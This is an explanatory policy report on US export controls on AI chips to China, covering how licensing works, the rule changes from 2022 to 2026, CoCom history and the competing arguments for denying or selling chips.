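# AI as a Weapon in State Competition and the Export Controls That Follow

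## Background: AI chips, dual-use technology and export licences

Governments increasingly treat artificial intelligence as a tool of state power, useful in war, hacking and propaganda. Since 2022 the United States has responded with export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can be exported to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The controls mainly cover the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, and they mainly target China.

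In May 2025 a research laboratory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, asked suppliers for sixteen H100 chips, a processor that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. US rules barred the sale of H100s to China without a licence, and a Chinese military buyer had almost no prospect of getting one. The laboratory wanted the chips to run two commercial language models, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, which bears on how radar and heat sensors pick out an object. McFaul and Bresnick, two analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe the request in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026). The request does not show that the laboratory received the chips, and they say that procurement notices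 do not let them gauge how much the PLA uses American chips. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, found the same restricted products in other Chinese military procurement records years after the first ban.

### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip (also known as an accelerator or GPU) is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. AI models need this because a modern model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights, and turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding with them. Training sets the weights by repeating a cycle in which the model makes predictions on a vast quantity of text or images, and the training program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly to reduce it. Inference is the use of the finished model, whose weights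 stay fixed.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model without its maker's help. DeepSeek and Alibaba have released "open-weight" models, whose weights are published, so an army laboratory can use them without signing a contract with either firm.

Training needs far more chips than inference. The DeepSeek model in the PLA request has about 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, which just fits on two H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so sixteen chips would serve a laboratory comfortably. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, take thousands of chips to train. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, examined by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on around 25,000 of Nvidia's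 older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. A single A100 would have needed roughly 6,500 years. The article also cites an estimate by Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, that a training run of 10^27 operations would occupy at least 200,000 chips. The chips have to exchange results constantly during training, which is less efficient across distant sites, so developers try to gather as many as they can in one place.

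Developers need chips for experiments and for serving customers as well as for final training runs. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity was about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, with about half of the 2025 capacity used for research and training and the other half for inference. To add up different chips in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure and multiplies by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million. US regulators use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about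 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

These numbers go out of date quickly. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A stock of chips that would have put a country at the frontier in 2023 would now leave it far behind, though those chips could still run a great many copies of a finished model.

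### Three uses as a weapon

In combat, an attacker can use AI to pick out targets from sensor data and to coordinate groups of drones. A defender can use it to detect approaching ships, aircraft or missiles sooner and to choose a response faster.

Hackers use AI to find flaws in software and break in through them, while defenders look for the same flaws to repair them first.

A state can use AI to produce persuasive messages, false personas and faked video for an influence operation, a covert or deceptive campaign to change what people believe or do. The targeted country can also use AI to detect this material, trace the accounts behind it and respond in time.

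The PLA has shown interest in all three. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* documents requests for decision support for targeting, and McFaul and Bresnick found requests for DeepSeek-based systems for "intelligent penetration" of networks and for "psychological attack". One PLA unit wanted a single DeepSeek system to do the ordinary office work of translating, summarising and writing documents, and also to analyse flight paths. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that US law calls an item "dual-use" if it has ordinary commercial uses and can also serve soldiers, terrorists, police forces or the builders of weapons of mass destruction. Unlike a missile, an H100 has many civilian buyers, so a regulator has to ask who will use the chip and for what.

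### The supply chain, and why governments control chips

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design most of them, using mostly American design software. Factories in Taiwan, chiefly TSMC's, manufacture the chips with machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography systems, which print the finest circuits with light of very short wavelength. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data quickly enough to keep it working. The locations of processor manufacturing are changing a little, and Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* lists South Korea and now Japan alongside Taiwan.

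Several of these steps are chokepoints, meaning that so few firms can perform them that the firms' governments can cut others off. The United States controls some of them and needs allies for the rest, so it negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking machines with its own.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies four properties that make compute, the computing power behind AI, convenient to regulate. It is concentrated, detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Compute is detectable in that large sites can be tracked from satellite images and building permits, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* does. OpenAI's chips alone drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for some 1.5 million American homes. Compute is excludable because chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to hand over, and it can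 be quantified in units such as the H100-equivalent.

The other ingredients of AI lack most of these properties. Data, algorithms and trained models are files or ideas that people can easily copy and send anywhere, and skilled engineers can change employers or countries. A government that wants to hold back a rival's AI therefore restricts chips first.

Excludability is weaker than it looks, however. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on abilities they do not themselves provide: checking how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detecting resale through third countries, and stopping a barred customer from renting the same computing power over the internet. In such a rental, known as remote access, the chips stay in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, while a customer in China sends in data and gets back the results. For years US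 regulators held that this was not an export, since the customer receives no commodity, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Ansari also expects chip manufacturing to become less concentrated over time, which would remove much of the leverage behind the controls.

### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The steps BIS sets out for exporters are easiest to follow with the example of the sixteen H100s.

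The exporter first checks whether US law covers the item. It covers goods that leave the United States, and the foreign direct product rule extends it to some goods made abroad, such as H100s, which are made in Taiwan. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made chip is subject to US controls if it is the "direct product" of listed American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant with essential equipment that is itself such a product. The version for AI chips applies when the supplier has "knowledge" that the chip is going to one of a list of countries, or to a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Since practically every advanced chip factory relies on American tools, the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip, whoever designed it. In May 2025 BIS even concluded that China's Huawei had developed its own Ascend AI chips in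 breach of US controls. A separate rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a minimal share of controlled American parts.

Next the exporter classifies the item on the Commerce Control List, where the most powerful AI chips have the code 3A090, and looks up the destination. China belongs to a group of countries under a US arms embargo, so the exporter needs a licence. The exporter must also consider the end user and the end use, either of which can create a licence requirement even if the item and the country do not. If no exception applies, the exporter files an application, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application on its merits. A "presumption of denial" means that BIS starts from refusal, which some lawyers describe as "effectively barring" the export. This presumption applied to H100s for China in May 2025.

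The Entity List is the main tool for restricting exports to particular buyers. BIS began publishing it in 1997 to name organisations involved in the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and it now covers foreign companies, institutes and individuals whose activities the US government considers contrary to its security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them specified goods, though Americans can still buy from them. By mid-2024 the list had roughly 715 Chinese entries, including Huawei, which has been on it since 2019.

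BIS lists companies by name, so a business can sometimes escape the restrictions by changing its name or owner. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts that Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list the new owner's company, and Honor went back to working with American suppliers. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed firms, but it suspended the extension within weeks as part of a bargain with Beijing, and the suspension currently runs to January 2027. The "knowledge" standard is another weakness because it limits an exporter's liability for what a customer does with the goods, though it does not protect sellers who know of a violation. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty over sales to China's National University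 of Defense Technology, a military institution on the list since 2015, and paid about $213 million in penalties.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS issued the first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022, cutting China off from the A100 and H100. Nvidia then made versions for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, and in 2023 BIS closed that loophole by judging chips on total processing performance and performance density. It added high-bandwidth memory to the controls in December 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration declined to enforce it. In August 2025 the administration allowed sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip, in return for 15% of the proceeds, and in January 2026 it moved the stronger H200 to case-by-case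 review, with a 25% tariff on chips passing through the United States. The latest rule tightens controls. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

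### Four views of the policy

McFaul and Bresnick are among those who want the United States to deny China advanced chips. Others want American companies to sell there, and their best-known advocate is Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang. The Chinese government opposes the controls and has restricted exports of its own, including gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets. A smaller group, mostly researchers so far, wants rival states to accept mutual limits. Ansari's survey of such proposals includes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. None of the proposals has got beyond the conceptual or early negotiating stage.

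Much of the disagreement among the four camps is about facts. They differ on how much AI strengthens an army, a hacking unit or a propaganda office, and on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. They differ on how much the rules restrict in practice, and on whether chips held by civilian Chinese companies strengthen the PLA, which can download those companies' models. They also disagree about whether the controls slow Chinese AI or mainly push China to build its own chips, and about what American firms lose in the meantime. It is also uncertain whether a government can embargo a model, since its weights are a file. The AI Diffusion Rule included such a control, but BIS repealed it in November 2026 without ever enforcing it.

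## The case for denying China advanced chips

The case for keeping advanced chips out of China rests on four premises: AI will shape military power, the country with the most compute will have the best AI, export controls can keep that compute from China, and the benefits of the controls outweigh the drawbacks. The policy makes sense only if all four are true. For instance, a ban that smugglers can easily get around would cost American companies sales without protecting anyone.

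Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, turned this reasoning into policy. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has made the best-known technical argument for the policy. His company competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back. David Feith, a former State Department and National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, made the case to the Senate in June 2026.

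### From a limited lead to the widest possible lead

In September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued its first rule on AI chips, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan announced a change of doctrine (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Under the previous "sliding scale" approach, the United States needed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

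The two doctrines diverge over time. Suppose that American chips double in performance every two years. Regulators who follow the sliding scale raise the limit as American products improve, so if they keep China two doublings behind, it always has a quarter of American performance. Regulators who want the widest lead freeze the limit at today's level, so China falls from a quarter of American performance now to a sixteenth after four years.

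Sullivan also gave the controls a more aggressive purpose, concluding that they could wear down an adversary's forces as well as prevent it from acquiring something new. He said that sanctions on Russia earlier that year had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. The January 2026 decision to consider sales of the H200, an older chip than Nvidia's best, partly returned to the sliding scale. Amodei told Bloomberg that month that such sales were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026).

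### Why AI, and why compute

*AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) supports the premise about military power with examples from recent wars. On the first night of its twelve-day war with Iran in 2025, Israel struck dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine launched drones from deep inside Russia at strategic aircraft on the ground. Feith does not separate what AI contributed to these operations from what spies and cheap drones contributed, so they are weak evidence about AI itself. Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments and companies in 2026, is a better example because the ability plainly belongs to the model. Both Feith and Amodei use it.

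Amodei's larger claim is about systems that do not exist yet. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, weapons research, drone manufacture and intelligence. He thinks a country three years behind such a rival could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. This thought experiment depends on his forecast of what AI will be able to do.

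The premise about compute has more support. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers use more compute to train them. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods lower the cost of reaching each level, and he guesses that it falls about fourfold a year. Developers still spend as much as before, or more, and get a better model. So if both countries learn the same methods, the one with more chips stays ahead.

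Amodei wrote the essay because DeepSeek seemed to refute this. In December 2024 the company had released V3, which came close to the best American models on some tasks and reportedly cost about $6 million to train. Anthropic's comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train roughly a year earlier. Amodei argued that a year of normal progress would make an equally good model about four times cheaper to train, and he estimated that V3 was weaker by another factor of two, so a cost eight times lower would have been on trend. He also cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. That would be within a factor of two or three of what the large American developers had, so DeepSeek would not be an example of success without compute.

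Feith accepts that talent, capital, energy and data also matter, and that China is strong in many of these. He calls compute the likely "decisive factor" because China is weakest there, citing an estimate that Huawei will produce 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

### CoCom and the question of whether controls can hold

The longest test of whether export controls can hold is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its members, which included the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, met in secret and had to decide unanimously (Bown 2023). They negotiated lists of banned goods in Paris without ever signing a treaty, and a member could ask for an exception if a listed item had lost its military importance.

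Computers were among the main goods on the lists, and CoCom controlled them roughly according to speed. Cain's *Computers and the Cold War* describes how Washington kept Britain engaged in the committee by letting it sell slower computers to the East while strictly controlling faster ones. The limits on supercomputers covered use as well as sale. The State Department's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985) records officials' concerns about uncontrolled access to machines on American soil. It also refers to an international regime that barred nationals of the proscribed countries from using supercomputers, much as BIS now tries to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

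By the early 1990s these limits were hard to keep up to date. Goodman, Levin and colleagues pointed out in *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian study, that manufacturers were selling fast microprocessors by the hundred thousand, that hundreds would fit in a suitcase, and that engineers could link them into powerful machines. In 1993 the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 million to 2 billion theoretical operations per second, and within about two years officials regarded 3 to 5 billion as mid-range. Goodman and colleagues found customised parts easier to control, because few firms make them and buyers cannot easily find substitutes. Today's AI chips resemble both kinds of part. Nvidia ships them in the millions, but almost all depend on a few factories and memory suppliers.

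Whether CoCom worked is disputed. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, credits export controls with a critical role in the West's victory. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, are more doubtful. They cite a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, that restrictions on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. They also cite a later Defense Department calculation that Soviet acquisition of Western technology, much of it by theft, had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s. Both estimates come from officials who ran or defended the controls, so they deserve some caution, but they imply that a leaky embargo can still delay a rival.

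The harder problem is that the Soviet Union might have lagged even without the embargo. Goodman and colleagues found that Soviet industry could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors when Western firms were putting over a million on a chip, and they blamed cumbersome political and economic structures as well as a weak technical base. The Soviet economy also made poor use of the machines it did get. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, describes Soviet bodies, including a truck plant, military factories, the state tourism operator and the Olympic Committee, bidding against each other for the same smuggled IBM computer.

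Feith argues that controls on China are holding, and points to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, where Washington has worked with the Netherlands since 2019 to keep ASML's machines out of China. He adds that Chinese executives complain about chip shortages and that Chinese buyers go to great lengths to smuggle. Smuggling shows that the chips are scarce and wanted, but it also relieves the scarcity when it succeeds. Amodei argued in 2025 that the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, and that a smuggler can hide $1 billion of trade but not $10 billion or $100 billion. This now looks optimistic, since Feith himself cites a median estimate that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. But the number of chips China needs has also grown, and that total is well under half of what OpenAI alone had by then.

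Feith's testimony is largely a list of gaps in the export controls. For months in 2025 and 2026, he said, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, because the administration had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. He is defending the tighter controls that Congress could enact more than the controls as they stood.

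### Denying the army or denying the industry

Advocates use the four premises to support two policies that are quite different in practice. Military denial is meant to keep chips from particular users and uses, such as the PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s. General denial is meant to hold back China's whole AI industry, on the grounds that the PLA can use anything the industry makes.

Denying chips to China's military requires a fairly short list of banned customers and some way of checking where chips end up, but a small leak can defeat it. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state arms firm Kongsberg broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines. A few machines were enough for the Leningrad shipyard to make quieter propellers, and Soviet submarines became much harder for NATO to track. Similarly, sixteen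 chips would be enough for a laboratory to run a published model.

General denial can work despite leaks of that size, because a few thousand smuggled chips do not change who can train the largest models. Amodei's argument about the scale of smuggling supports only general denial. The Soviet case suggests that a government short of computing power gives its armed forces priority. Goodman and colleagues report that Soviet users put much effort into algorithms that compensated for poor hardware, and the study's Russian authors judged the results very successful for high-priority work. A country can have too few chips for a competitive AI industry but enough for its most important weapons programmes.

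The reason to attempt general denial is that civilian AI may reach the PLA even if the US blocks sales to military buyers. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) writes that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms", and that civilian advances therefore flow directly into its security services. If so, chips sold to Alibaba would also help the PLA, and blocking only military buyers would leave most of the problem unsolved.

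Controls on chips alone are not enough, because China could make its own, so the United States must also restrict chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory and persuade Japan and the Netherlands to do the same. It must watch Chinese subsidiaries abroad, the data centres that rent to them, and the countries through which smugglers ship chips. It must also address distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Feith wants Congress to pass separate bills on chip sales, chipmaking machines, rented compute, smuggling and distillation, and BIS has since restricted some of the renting. A full strategy of control, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes it, might go as far as sharing the most advanced AI technology only with a small group of close allies and shutting out countries such as India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

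Sullivan's own formula, "small yard, high fence", calls for tight restrictions on a few technologies and open trade in the rest. CoCom's members also meant to be selective, but their lists kept growing, as Lind and Mastanduno describe. In 1976 the Bucy Report, written for the Pentagon, urged controls on manufacturing know-how as well as on finished products, and favoured restricting even commercial computers because they would help Soviet society get used to advanced technology. After the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed its partners to tighten limits on ordinary personal computers. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno of fighting daily to keep the yard small, against pressure from the Defense Department and other agencies. General denial makes the yard harder to keep small, because its reasoning applies to almost any input to an AI industry.

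### Why short forecasts strengthen the case

A three-year lead matters more if something decisive happens during it. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, both countries would have such systems, and he feared that China would put more of its talent and capital into military uses and combine them with its larger industrial base. If it could not, the United States and its allies would have them alone for a time, and might then keep the lead because AI systems can help build better ones. In his 2026 essay, he expected AI to reach that level if scaling continued for another year or two, so the likely date is slightly later than he first thought.

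Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, make explicit that the case for denial depends on forecasts. They combine three uncertainties: whether AI progress leads to superintelligence (AI that far outpaces people and can improve itself) or levels off for a long period; whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs; and whether China is racing for the frontier. If superintelligence is within reach, copying is hard and China is racing, they would tighten export controls "to the limits of enforceability". If AI levels off and copying is easy, controls bring less benefit and might hinder the spread of American systems abroad. If China builds a workable supply of its own chips, chip controls become nearly useless. Sullivan and Feldman do not say which future is most likely, so their article supports denial less firmly than Sullivan's 2022 speech.

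Forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon also make stealing it more valuable. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objects that China could steal the first very powerful models almost at once. It adds that Amodei could partly answer this objection, because China might still lack the chips to run enough copies to compete.

### The main objection, and the replies

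Lind and Mastanduno object that controls weaken over time as the lists grow, allies lose patience, and the target finds suppliers or learns to do without. The Soviet Union had forty years to adapt and mostly failed because its factories could not make use of the technology its spies stole, but Chinese companies can. Huawei, which American commentators described as crippled after the 2019 restrictions, recovered, developed its own operating system and now makes AI chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) adds that Chinese engineers were learning to use compute more efficiently because it was scarce, so the controls might be speeding up the progress they were meant to slow, while American firms lost sales.

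Sullivan replies that Chinese leaders had made a domestic chip industry a top priority, and spent heavily on it, before anyone contemplated the controls. Feith observes that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and shipbuilding without comparable American restrictions to provoke it. These replies show that the controls did not create China's ambition, but the controls may still have strengthened it, since a company that cannot buy from Nvidia has a stronger reason to buy from Huawei. Feith's examples also slightly support his opponents, because they show how well Chinese industry absorbs technology. Amodei gives a stronger reply to the point about efficiency, arguing that DeepSeek had plenty of chips and that American developers will adopt its methods too.

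Advocates disagree about how long the controls must last. If Amodei is right about timing, they need to hold for only a few years, and CoCom's controls held for at least that long. Sullivan expects a contest with "no end date", so he needs them to last. His best reason to hope they will is that some of today's chokepoints have fewer suppliers than any CoCom had. Toshiba agreed to sell the Soviets its milling machines after it learned that French firms were already selling them similar ones, whereas a Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy an extreme-ultraviolet machine from ASML has no other supplier. Most other chipmaking equipment has several suppliers, and Feith complains that Japanese and Dutch firms are still selling it to China.

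## The case for selling American chips abroad

Some Americans think that export controls that push Chinese companies from Nvidia to Huawei harm the United States more than the sales would have. The best known is Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026. In government, the main advocate of sales was David Sacks, an investor whom President Trump appointed as his AI and cryptocurrency "czar".

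Sullivan and Amodei want the largest possible lead in capability, whereas Sacks measures success by market share. He told an audience in Pittsburgh that the United States would have won if American companies held, say, 80% of the AI market in five years, but would have done something "very, very wrong" if Huawei held that share, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*.

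### How sales could protect the lead

The argument depends on software at least as much as on chips. Programmers write AI code for Nvidia's processors with CUDA, a set of tools and libraries the company has built up since 2007, and code tuned for CUDA needs reworking before it runs well on another firm's chips. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), Huang describes a feedback loop in which more installed chips attract more developers, their work improves the applications that run on those chips, and better applications sell more chips. He says that half of the world's AI developers are in China, so leaving that market would weaken the loop everywhere.

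Selling chips to China also gives Nvidia revenue that it can spend on its next generation of chips and that might otherwise go to Huawei. Sacks explained the government's reasoning in a radio interview, *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (Hewitt, 2025). China is the world's second-largest chip market, and Sacks said that if Huawei has it to itself, the company can reach the scale it needs to export cheap chips all over the world. He wanted to sell China "lagging" chips such as the H200, which would take customers from Huawei and keep Chinese programmers on CUDA, and to reserve the leading chips for others. This added a commercial reason for the old sliding scale.

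Chinese developers publish many of the most popular open-weight models. In April 2026, Huang warned the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if they tune those models for Huawei's hardware, ministries and companies in India, Africa and the Middle East that want to run them will get the best results by buying Huawei's chips. He compared this to telecommunications, where he blames policy for the disappearance of American equipment makers from most of the world, though he did not say which policies. The comparison is loose because Lucent, the largest of those makers, never recovered from the telecoms crash of the early 2000s and merged with France's Alcatel in 2006.

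Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, and said the April 2025 ban on the H20 made the company write off $5.5 billion and forgo another $15 billion in sales. He may still be right, as may Amodei, who also has a commercial interest, but the estimates of lost markets and of programmers tied to American chips come largely from Nvidia. The White House has also applied its own logic inconsistently. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) points out that if revenue helps Chinese companies build faster, it must help American ones too, yet the government demanded a share of Nvidia's Chinese sales.

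### How firmly the platform holds its users

Patel pressed Huang on whether developers are locked in. He noted that Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, and that neither Tesla's cars nor Apple's phones stopped Chinese firms from building successful rivals. Huang replied that a driver can switch car brands in a day but computing platforms are very hard to replace, citing the long lives of the x86 and Arm processor families.

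Both may be right, but about different customers. A university group or small company seldom has engineers to spare for rewriting its code, while a developer that spends billions of dollars on computing does. But advocates of denial care most about the large developers, and at least one in China, Zhipu, has already switched. Its GLM-5, an open model with strong coding ability, relied entirely on domestic chips, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026).

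Patel also asked how Nvidia could be sure to beat Huawei in open competition if China would build the same AI without Nvidia. Huang answered that people take the worse product when it is the only one on offer. His answer is consistent, but in giving it he concedes much of the case for denying China the chips, because if Nvidia's chips are better, Chinese developers who can buy them have more computing power than they otherwise would. Huang thinks the difference is small, since China has abundant energy and can link larger numbers of weaker chips. But China would have to make enough of them, and the estimate of Huawei's output that Feith cites suggests the difference is large.

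The decision in January 2026 to consider licences for the H200 partly tested this argument. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Tang and Tran (2026) cite an estimate that the terms would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. That was more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make that year. Tang and Tran conclude that imported H200s would be a "temporary bridge", helping Chinese companies train frontier models until Chinese production caught up, but would not keep those companies on American technology, because Beijing was pushing them towards domestic suppliers regardless.

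By May 2026 Washington had approved licences for some Chinese customers, but Nvidia was still forecasting no revenue from China, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. Sacks had anticipated this in December, when he told Hewitt that Beijing understood the American reasoning and would probably keep the chips out to build up Huawei. The strategy therefore never had a full trial, but the reason is a weakness in the strategy itself. Customers become dependent on a platform when nobody is trying to prevent it, and the Chinese government is trying to prevent it. If it admits only the chips its developers urgently need, China gains computing power and the United States gains some revenue without creating lasting dependence.

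This objection does not apply to a more modest version of the argument. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes an American calculation that a complete cutoff could speed up the development of substitutes, while limits on the number and power of chips could keep a rival in a "long-term follower position" more efficiently. On this view, the sales are justified if they slow Huawei down more than they speed up Chinese AI, even if they don't make China permanently dependent. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to compare them.

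### Selling to everyone else

The market-share argument is stronger outside China, because most governments have no domestic company like Huawei to protect. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) calls for driving the adoption of American AI systems, hardware and standards worldwide, while preventing adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. The policy is aimed at allies and partners, so someone who wants to deny China every advanced chip could support it. It conflicts with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed chips to many friendly countries as well. Huang told Stratechery that the rule was "exactly wrong" for America, because it protected the model layer of the industry at the expense of the other layers.

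An executive order issued the same month led to the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies assemble a complete AI package, and the Commerce Department decides whether selling it abroad serves the national interest. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists the five layers a package must cover: chips and related infrastructure, data pipelines, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care. The department presumes a package is American enough if at least 51% of the hardware's value originates in the United States. Foreign companies may join unless they are Chinese-owned or based in China.

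American officials then offer foreign buyers the approved packages from what the department calls a "menu". Sellers get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licences and priority referrals for federal financing. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, and the department named the first 33 packages on 16 November, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the department's current term for AI. Salesforce, a business software company, is offering AI agents that run on its own cloud service and use both its own models and other companies'.

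In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. Salesforce's package illustrates their concern, since the company already supports government work in more than 30 countries. A sale that displaced a Chinese bidder would be a stronger test, and the United Arab Emirates comes closer to this. By the Fudan researchers' account, it agreed to remove Huawei equipment and invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects, and Washington approved exports of advanced Nvidia chips.

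Buyers also have to trust the seller. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) advises American allies to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control, because Washington's policy keeps changing. It changed again on the day the department named its 33 packages, when BIS released a rule on rented computing power. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies can avoid the requirement by reporting their shipments, but local buyers cannot.

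### Spreading a technology and inventing it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a reason to care about the spread of AI. He argues that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, mainly by adopting it widely, and that being the first to invent it matters much less. He says such a technology raises productivity in many parts of the economy, but only after decades in which firms reorganise and workers learn to use it. A common view holds instead that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits while its lead lasts.

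In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, which relied on a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. Japan fell short, Ding argues, because American businesses adopted computers more widely, helped by universities that trained far more people to write software.

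Ding and Allan Dafoe apply similar reasoning to war in *Engines of Power* (2023). Electricity changed communications, ships and factories rather than producing one decisive weapon, and much of its effect on armies came late and through the wider economy. If AI follows this pattern, most of its military value will come from a productive economy and a skilled workforce, so it is a mistake to treat it as a weapon that a government can withhold.

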